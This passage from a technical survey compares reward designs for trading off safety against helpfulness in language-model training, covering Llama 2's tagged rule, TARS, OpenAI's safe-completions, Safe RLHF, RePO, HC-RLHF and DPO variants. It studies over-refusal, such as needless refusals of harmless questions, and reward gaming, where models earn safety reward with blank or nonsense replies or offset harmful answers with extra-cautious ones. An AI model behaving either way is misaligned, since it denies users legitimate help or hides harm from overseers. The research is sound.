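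The rule also lets a small change in the safety score greatly change the reward. An untagged answer with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.66 gets a reward of 0.66, but if its safety score drops to 0.14, its reward drops to 0.14. An unsafe answer can also get a higher reward than a safe one. Meta's needless refusal of the question about "sex in a pan" scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. On an untagged prompt, it would get a reward of 0.07, half that of a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14.

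### How the tag decides the winner

The three answers to the request for a comedy roast were A, the insulting jokes; B, a caution followed by mild jokes; and C, a refusal. If Meta had tagged the request, C would win with its safety score of 0.94, just ahead of B's 0.91. If Meta hadn't tagged it, A would win with its helpfulness score of 0.66, because its safety score of 0.18 is slightly above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, A would get its safety score of 0.18 instead, and B would win with its helpfulness score of 0.48.

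So B loses whether or not the request has a tag, because the rule uses only one quality at a time and B is second-best on both. Yet B is probably the answer most developers would want.

The chat model doesn't see the tags, which weakens this result. If it is trained on many similar requests, some tagged and some not, it learns the answer with the highest average reward. On the raw scores, this average is a weighted sum in which the weight on safety equals the share of requests that are tagged, so B would win when that share is between 20% and 70%. The logit shifts this range because it stretches the gap between B and C from 0.03 to 0.44 on safety, but only from 0.07 to 0.28 on helpfulness. B then wins when 16% to 39% of the requests are tagged, and refusal wins above that. Meta introduced the logit for stability, but it also makes refusal more attractive on ambiguous requests.

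Tagging is hard to do consistently, as the errors in OpenAI's automatic labels showed. A wrong tag matters more than a wrong score because it removes one of the two qualities from the reward completely. If a harmless request gets a tag by mistake, training rewards the model for a useful answer only as far as the safety score happens to reflect usefulness.

### A different reward for each kind of prompt

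Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, took the separation further. Their method, TARS, trains a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason at length before it answers. They gave each prompt a type according to the dataset it came from. Harmful prompts earn a safety reward, while harmless and ambiguous ones earn a reward for completing the task. (Their ambiguous prompts are what this field also calls borderline prompts.)

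The safety reward comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. If m is the highest of these ratings, the reward is

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cut-off at 0.1 gives every clearly harmless answer the same reward. Otherwise GRPO, the training algorithm, would magnify tiny differences between safe answers. The task reward comes from GRM, a public reward model trained on general preferences. Both rewards drop to zero if the model doesn't mark its reasoning correctly.

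Unlike Llama 2's rule, TARS does not check safety on prompts labelled harmless. On harmful prompts, the reward does not favour useful answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could earn the full reward by refusing, leaving the answer blank or replying that cocktails are sweet. When they trained only on harmful prompts, the safety reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too.

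Adding harmless prompts prevented this collapse. The reward formula has no weight for balancing safety against helpfulness, so the balance has to be set through the prompt mix. Kim and colleagues trained models on 2,000 prompts each, of which 10% to 90% were harmful. A higher share of harmful prompts made the models safer against attacks but increased over-refusal. It also shortened their reasoning. Including borderline prompts among the harmless ones reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same.

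They also tested whether splitting the reward was necessary by using GRM to score the answers to every prompt, including the harmful ones. The two approaches, and a combination of both, produced similar frontiers. At a given level of safety, the split reward did little to reduce over-refusal, but it gave a wider range of outcomes, including safer models that refused more. That range is useful to a developer who wants control over the balance, but the result is weak evidence that separate rewards are better in themselves.

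Reasoning seems to have mattered more than the split. Models trained with the same rewards and prompts, but without reasoning, had a worse trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The experiments used one small model, and larger models may respond differently.

### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

Both Llama 2's tags and TARS's labels classify the prompt, but the same prompt can come from people with very different intentions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The model answered in full when asked in neutral, technical language for the electrical details needed to set off fireworks from a distance, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

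Requests like these are called dual-use because the information has both legitimate and harmful uses. If a model can only comply or refuse, its choice depends on a guess about what the user wants the information for. OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, is based on how much harm the answer itself could do. GPT-5, trained this way, declined to give the electrical details but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

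The change needed a new content policy. OpenAI's older rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, a user can now get a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but no working instructions. If the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

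Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then answers directly, gives only general guidance, or refuses and suggests alternatives. A judge model filters out the unsafe results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

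Yuan and colleagues then apply reinforcement learning, using one reward model to score each answer's safety (s) and another to score its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation gets a safety score of 0, a minor one gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that fully complies gets 1. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative.

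### What multiplying the scores does

The final reward is the product of the two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The next table applies the product to Meta's published scores for the roast request and the dessert question, alongside Llama 2's rule before the logit and whitening. The highest reward for each request is in bold.

| Answer | Llama 2 rule, tagged | Llama 2 rule, untagged | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
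| Roast A: insulting jokes | 0.18 | **0.66** | 0.12 |
| Roast B: a caution, then mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | **0.44** |
| Roast C: a refusal | **0.94** | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Dessert: a wrong but harmless description | 0.53 | **0.18** | **0.10** |
| Dessert: a refusal | **0.92** | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The product favours B for the roast and avoids the needless refusal of the dessert question, and neither prompt needs a tag. A weighted sum gives both results only when the weight on safety is between 0.20 and 0.22. These are just two requests, and OpenAI's reward models would score the answers differently, but the example shows why multiplying is attractive.

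The product responds to proportional changes. Moving from B to C raises safety by about 3% and lowers helpfulness by about 15%, so the reward falls. Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 27% but multiplies safety by five, so the reward rises. If a request is harmless and every answer has a safety score close to 1, differences in reward come almost entirely from helpfulness, as a developer would want.

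Multiplying scores also changes which mistakes in their scales matter. With a product, doubling every safety score doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant to every safety score can. The reverse is true with a sum. The developer must therefore decide carefully what deserves a score of zero. OpenAI's reward models have fixed meanings for 0 and 1.

A product can also select balanced answers that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose one answer scores 0.95 on safety and 0.20 on helpfulness, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.55 on both. One of the first two always has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, but the third has the highest product, 0.30 compared with 0.19.

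The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that a bare refusal, with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0, earns zero, the same as dangerous instructions with a safety score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 1. If a model produced only these two kinds of answer, the reward would not favor refusing. Credit for indirect help solves this problem, because a refusal that explains itself and offers an alternative earns more than zero.

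The size of that credit then acts as an implicit weight. If the reward model raised C's helpfulness from 0.41 to 0.47 for a well-explained refusal, C would overtake B. Too much credit could teach a model to refuse politely when it should answer, and too little would leave it with no safe way to earn a reward on a harmful request.

The second weakness is that a product doesn't enforce a firm limit. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. But an answer with a minor violation, scoring 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, earns 0.72, which is more than the 0.70 earned by a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7. Extra helpfulness can make up for any violation with a safety score above zero, so the result depends on how harshly the reward model scores minor violations.

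### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled its small reasoning model o4-mini and were meant to differ only in their safety training: one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the user's intent from the prompt, checked each answer against OpenAI's policy, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness averages include only the safe answers. The table shows how the results changed from the refusal-trained model to the one trained with safe-completions.

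| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Up 9 points | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Up more than 1 point | Up 10 points | Substantially higher |

Safety improved on dual-use prompts, as intended. It also improved in the controlled pair, so GPT-5's greater general ability can't be the whole explanation. However, the controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

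The gain of more than one point in helpfulness on malicious prompts probably reflects better refusals rather than the model giving malicious users more of what they asked for. On the grader's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives can score 3. Safe-completion training rewards the model for these additions. Better refusals are worth having, but the smaller gains on benign and dual-use prompts are a better guide to how much ordinary users benefit.

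OpenAI also measured how serious the remaining failures were. A grader that hadn't seen the policy rated each unsafe answer by the severity and likelihood of the harm. The unsafe answers from both safe-completion models were less serious than those from their comparison models. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

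These percentages could fall just because a model made more minor mistakes. If a model gave 40 serious and 60 minor unsafe answers, adding another 60 minor ones would reduce the serious share from 40% to 25% without preventing any harm. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues repeated their main severity analysis as a share of all answers, including safe ones, and found the same shift towards milder harm. In the controlled pair, the rate of unsafe answers to the biological prompts did not change, while helpfulness rose by about half a point.

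### How far the evidence goes

The main results depend on OpenAI's own graders and policy. To check them, the company asked people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair using their own idea of safety instead of the policy, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
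|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest category, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5. Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked them to weigh safety and helpfulness together. The gains are therefore unlikely to be just a product of the automatic graders. But the human test left out hate speech, erotic content and private information, and people without expert knowledge may not recognise when a technical answer is dangerous.

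The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The policy also changed between them. Refusal training taught o3 to refuse or comply based on the request, so a grader that checks how much detail an answer gives may penalise o3 for answers its training encouraged.

Even the models in the controlled pair differ in several ways. The safe-completion model had different examples in the first stage of training, a score that gives credit for indirect help, and a reward that multiplies the two scores. OpenAI didn't compare it with a model trained on a weighted sum of the same scores, so the experiment supports safe-completions as a method but doesn't show that multiplication is why it works.

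GPT-5's faster model, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the model it replaced, on difficult conversations modelled on real traffic. The newer model was significantly safer on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. It was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity. This may be because partial answers suit illicit requests, where leaving out operational details removes most of the danger, while a hateful message has no such details to leave out.

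### Use since GPT-5

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public account of the method, presents it as the next step after the rule-based rewards for GPT-4 and says the company plans to continue the research. Other developers have moved in a similar direction with different training signals. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which reports a preference for answers that both follow the policy and help more, although Anthropic didn't explicitly multiply two scores to produce it.

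It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For such a model, even a partial answer to an attacker could be dangerous. *Path to Astra*, published the same month, describes OpenAI's protection against misuse as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of abuse. It credits new training techniques with raising the share of disallowed cyber requests that the model refuses under attack from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra.

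Those refusal rates don't show which reward OpenAI used. A model trained on the product would also refuse a request when it could not safely meet any part of it, and a stricter cyberattack policy would put more requests in that category.

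## Helpfulness under a safety limit: weights that adjust during training

A developer who uses a weighted sum has to decide before training how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Deciding how much harm is acceptable is often easier. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2023, the developer sets a maximum for the average harm of the model's answers, and the training program raises or lowers the weight on safety to keep the average within that limit.

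### Separate labels for help and harm

Crowdworkers first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, which range from hate speech to animal abuse, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then compare two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Workers initially had trouble treating the two qualities separately, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the answer key at least 90% of the time.

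To see whether separate questions helped, Dai and colleagues had the first round's answers labelled again with a single overall preference. Workers agreed with each other clearly more often on the separate questions (69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness) than on the single one (61.65%), though none of these figures is high, since random choices between two answers would agree half the time. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the single ones. A model trained on the single preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

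### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, which scores an answer higher the more harmful it is. A cost is therefore a safety score with its sign reversed.

The usual pairwise loss doesn't fix a score at which an answer becomes safe, so Meta had to choose Llama 2's threshold after training. Safe RLHF instead uses the safe and unsafe labels to fix the boundary at zero during training. If c is the cost of an answer, the loss for each pair is

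$$-\log\sigma\big(c_{\text{worse}} - c_{\text{better}}\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_{\text{worse}}\,c_{\text{worse}}\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_{\text{better}}\,c_{\text{better}}\big)$$

where "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. This is the same as comparing each answer with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary and costs zero.

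Both kinds of information matter because labels alone can't show which of two unsafe answers is worse. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, training reduced harm much less efficiently. The cost model still makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds put 86% of answers on the correct side of zero and ranked 70% of pairs correctly. A model can therefore meet a limit on measured cost and still give some low-cost answers that people would call unsafe.

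### How the weight changes

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. If r is the helpfulness score, the aim is to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le L$$

The limit L was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

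The method turns the limit into a changing penalty. A number called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, sets how much helpfulness the model loses for each point of cost. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, PPO trains the chat model on the combined reward

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1 + \lambda}$$

In the second, the program compares a moving average of recent costs, c̄, with the limit and updates the multiplier:

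$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - L)$$

Here α is a small learning rate. If the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, and training gives more relative weight to helpfulness. The logarithm keeps λ above zero, so the model is never rewarded for harm.

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost stayed five points above the limit, λ would reach about 1.9 after ten updates, raising cost's share of the total weight from 50% to 66%. If it stayed five points below, λ would fall to about 0.66 and the share to 40%. λ rises faster than it falls because updates are larger when λ is larger. A very small λ therefore takes many updates to rise again when harmful answers return.

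Adjusting λ during training removes one difficulty with a fixed weight, because no one has to measure how spread out the reward model's scores are. If the scores were twice as spread out, λ would automatically settle about twice as high to meet the same limit. The developer still has to know what a cost of −3 means, because the limit is in the cost model's units.

### The comparison with fixed weights

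Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with models trained on r − νc with a fixed weight ν. They tried seven values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF improved the model more than either.

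This result is a little surprising because Safe RLHF is also maximising a weighted sum at any given moment. In theory, training with the weight fixed at λ's final value should have the same best model. The seven weights may have missed that value, or changing the weight as the model learns may help. A run with ν set to λ's final value would have distinguished these explanations.

The KL penalty may also have affected the comparison. Safe RLHF splits the penalty equally between reward and cost, so dividing by 1 + λ leaves its strength unchanged. The formula for the fixed-weight models doesn't include this division. At a weight of 100, the cost term would be much larger than a KL penalty of ordinary size, and the model could move much further from its starting point.

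The experiment better supports the practical case for Safe RLHF, which found a good balance between helpfulness and safety in one training run. A search over seven fixed weights took seven training runs and did not find such a balance.

### Results after three rounds

The three rounds cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% and also made the model more helpful. Both people and GPT-4 compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table also shows the win rate against the starting model that each gain implies.

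| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |

By the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly preserved its harmlessness while helpfulness rose, as the changing multiplier should allow.

All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, single-turn conversations and an evaluation set that the researchers built. That set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories with others from public datasets and red-teaming. The paper reports no over-refusal rate. The gains in helpfulness make widespread needless refusal unlikely on these prompts, but they don't show how the model handles borderline ones. When judging harmlessness, GPT-4 was also instructed to look for more helpful information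 once an answer was safe, so its harmlessness and helpfulness scores overlap.

### Meeting the limit with harmful answers

An average can hide a minority of dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives 95 answers with a cost of −1 and 5 with a cost of +10. The average is

$$\frac{95 \times (-1) + 5 \times 10}{100} = -0.45$$

The model meets a limit of zero even though 5% of its answers are harmful. It would fail a stricter limit of −3, but it could meet that limit by lowering the cost of each of its 95 safe answers to −4. The average cost would then be −3.3, and the same five answers would still be harmful.

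Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". The combined reward encourages it because lowering a safe answer's cost from −1 to −4 raises the reward as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from 10 to 7. If the cost model gives refusals the lowest costs, the easiest way to lower the average may be to make safe answers needlessly cautious. The model could then over-refuse on some prompts and still give dangerous answers to others.

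The problem also appears in practice. Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The model's average cost on test prompts was −6.92, far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers exceeded that limit.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with

$$c^{+} = \max(c,\, 0)$$

Safe answers now count as zero, however low their cost, so they can't offset harmful ones. In the example above, the average of c⁺ is 0.5, and it reaches zero only if every answer is safe.

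In each training batch, RePO separates safe answers from unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, so the model gains nothing by making them more cautious. On the unsafe answers, it subtracts λ times the cost from the helpfulness reward. λ rises after every batch that contains an unsafe answer and never falls. The researchers cap it to keep training under control.

The table compares the two methods on two starting models. The cost model judged safety on one set of test prompts and GPT-4 on another, so the two safety columns aren't directly comparable.

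| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
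| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, the two methods reached similar average costs, but RePO reduced the share of unsafe answers from 9.4% to 3.9% and had a higher helpfulness score. A separate experiment started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

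The cost model that scored these answers had also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order but rated far more answers unsafe, including 28% of those from RePO's best model. RePO therefore comes closer to making every answer safe but doesn't achieve it. The main results also don't separate needless refusals from other unhelpful answers, so it is unclear how much over-refusal RePO avoids by no longer rewarding extra caution.

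### Testing the limit before release

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from the answers it samples during training, and the true average may be higher. High-confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF, deals with this uncertainty. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe a method with three steps:

1. The developer sets aside some prompts for a final test.
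2. The program trains the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
3. The model answers the prompts set aside, and the program calculates an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the program returns no model.

For m test answers, the bound is

$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{\text{std}(c)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

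where t depends on the required confidence and the number of answers. With 90% confidence, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

This guarantee still covers only the average cost. The model with 95 safe answers in every 100 has an average cost of −0.45 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. On 4,000 test prompts, its upper bound would be about −0.40, so the model would pass a limit of zero. On 40 prompts, the bound would be just above zero, so the model would fail. Adding test prompts makes the estimate of the average more certain, which makes this model more likely to pass even though 5% of its answers are harmful.

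The researchers tested the guarantee with 30 runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time, so the result fits the promised rate. In another test, with a single run at each limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

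The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which attackers looking for weaknesses won't do. The second is that the cost model correctly places the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Safe RLHF uses label terms to fix that boundary at zero, but HC-RLHF leaves them out. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, so a cost of zero doesn't reliably separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and the limit has no clear meaning even if the statistical test is sound.

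### Limiting the worst answers

Some of the same researchers later turned to the spread of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the new model's answers from lowest to highest and do the same for the starting model. They compare the two lists position by position and require the new model's costs to be lower by a set amount in total:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_{+}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

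Q(q) is the cost below which a fraction q of the answers fall. The plus sign means that only improvements count, and the function w sets the weight given to each quantile level q.

If every position has equal weight, a model can still meet the requirement by making its safe answers safer. Putting more weight on the highest costs prevents this. One option is to put weight only on the most harmful answers, which controls their average cost, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

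The experiments used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and measured the safety of its answers with the cost model. With equal weights, 92% of answers were safe, about the same as the 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR weighting raised this to 97%, and three smoother weightings that also emphasised high costs reached 96%. A weighting that focused on a single position in the list reached only 88%. Neither this weighting nor the equal one gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper says its models consistently did.

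The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model but a lower cost among its worst answers, so ranking the two by average cost would have favoured Safe RLHF despite its worse extremes. The CVaR model was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, whereas the three smoother weightings kept helpfulness about the same. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the best of these three improved modestly on Safe RLHF. GPT-4o-mini judged its answers less harmful on 30% of prompts and more harmful on 21%, with the rest tied.

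Averages hide extremes outside language models too. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) finds that in simulated navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs reached 4.4 to 18.2 times the safety limit, even for programs whose average was within it. Safe runs on these tasks either achieved little or were too rare for training to control the worst cases. In simulated walking and running, safe runs were common and still scored well. Similarly, if a chat model can't often find answers to risky prompts that are both safe and useful, a stricter limit on its worst answers will mostly teach it to refuse.

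### Degrees of harm

Safe RLHF's safety labels have only two values, so rude language and instructions for a terrorist attack can both get the label "unsafe". Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, added three levels of severity to a dataset of 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts:

- Minor harm has a brief, small effect on individuals, who can recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It can seriously hurt individuals or have a limited effect on groups, and needs a response from government or professionals.
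- Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and needs a national or international response.

Of the unsafe answers, 13.5% were minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. The moderate category is so broad that the labels don't distinguish between most unsafe answers by severity.

The researchers used the severity levels to train a moderation model, which identified the level correctly 85% of the time overall but recognised only 64% of severe cases as severe. Their cost model still learned from the two-value labels, but its scores broadly followed people's ratings of how unsafe an answer was, and a score of zero matched the point where those ratings changed from unsafe to safe. A developer could also set a separate, stricter limit on severe harm, with its own multiplier, so that avoiding many minor harms couldn't make up for one severe harm.

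The dataset also has both separate and single preferences, which the researchers used to train three models. Win rates on helpfulness were 3 to 6 percentage points higher with separate labels. Harmlessness improved by 5 to 6 points for two of the models and by 0.4 for the third. The models with separate labels also used Safe RLHF while the others used ordinary RLHF, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

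### Grading refusals

Labelling answers as safe or unsafe also treats all refusals alike. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that read images as well as text, scores answers on a seven-point safety scale from −3 to 3. Harmful answers get negative scores. A bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal that warns the user and explains the danger gets 2 or 3. The models that supplied answers for the dataset rarely wrote short refusals, so the researchers took 4% of the answers from a model that did. Without these examples, the cost model's scores for bare refusals would be unreliable.

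Under the two-value labels, once a model has learned to refuse, only the comparisons or the helpfulness reward can encourage it to say more. With the graded scale, the safety score itself rewards an explanation. OpenAI's safe-completions have a similar effect because their helpfulness score gives credit for indirect help.

Training with images was highly unstable, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether the data, the settings or the method was the cause. They added a bound on the safety budget to stabilize training, and report that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

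The scale ranks refusals against each other but doesn't measure whether the model should have refused at all, so a thoughtful warning in reply to a harmless question could still score 3. Only the helpfulness reward discourages that answer, and its influence depends on λ. A developer who uses graded refusals therefore still needs borderline prompts in the training data, with comparisons in which a direct answer beats even a well-written refusal.

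## Training directly on preference pairs, without a reward model

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and fresh answers from the chat model throughout training. DPO needs only stored preference pairs, so the developer has to build the balance between safety and helpfulness into the pairs or the loss.

### Where the weight sits

For one pair of answers to a prompt, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

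Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the whole answer. This is the pairwise loss for reward models, except that an answer's score is now its implicit reward r̂, which is β times the logarithm of π/π₀. The constant β plays the same role as the weight on the KL penalty, and 0.1 is a common value.

Each training step changes the model in the direction

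$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_{\text{rejected}}-\hat r_{\text{chosen}}\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(\text{chosen})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{rejected})\big]$$

The bracket raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, and the σ factor sets how hard the step pushes.

In the wifi example, suppose a labeller prefers the helpful but unsafe answer, which names an app, to the one advising against it, and training then raises the app answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the other's by 15. With β at 0.1, the gap in implicit reward is 2. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the σ factor from 0.5 to 0.12, so the pair will have little further effect on training.

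If the label is swapped and nothing else changes, the loss jumps to 2.13, the σ factor rises to 0.88, and the bracket changes sign. Each step now makes the advice more likely and the app less likely, and the update is about seven times as large as the last one before the swap.

The number of pairs labelled each way matters too. If labellers prefer the safe answer in a fraction p of many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one by

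$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, an even split of labels leaves the odds of the safe answer unchanged, a 60% share in its favour multiplies them by about 58, and a 70% share by about 4,800. If every label favours the safe answer, the odds have no upper limit, because the loss keeps falling as they grow.

Leaving safety pairs out can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points. The rate fell by 6.8 points in a version that was trained on safety material late in pretraining.

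A developer can also add a margin to the loss for certain pairs, which makes training widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses for longer. SafeDPO, described below, does this.

### BFPO gives every pair a target

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts from a ranking of individual answers. Safe and helpful answers rank first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones. Unsafe and helpful answers rank last because detailed instructions do more damage than vague ones.

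Their method, BFPO, turns this ranking into a number for each pair. Let a be the more helpful answer and b the less helpful one, and let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}-\frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,\qquad g=\tfrac32 s_a-\tfrac12 s_b-\alpha$$

The constant τ plays the part of β. With α at 0.5, the value in the experiments, g takes four values.

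| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | g |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

The wifi pair belongs in the last row, so training moves the model towards the advice. Because the loss is squared, it also penalises overshooting the target, whereas DPO has no target.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with α at zero, minimising this loss gives the same best model as reinforcement learning on the reward

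$$(S+\bar S)\,\big(H+\tfrac12\big)$$

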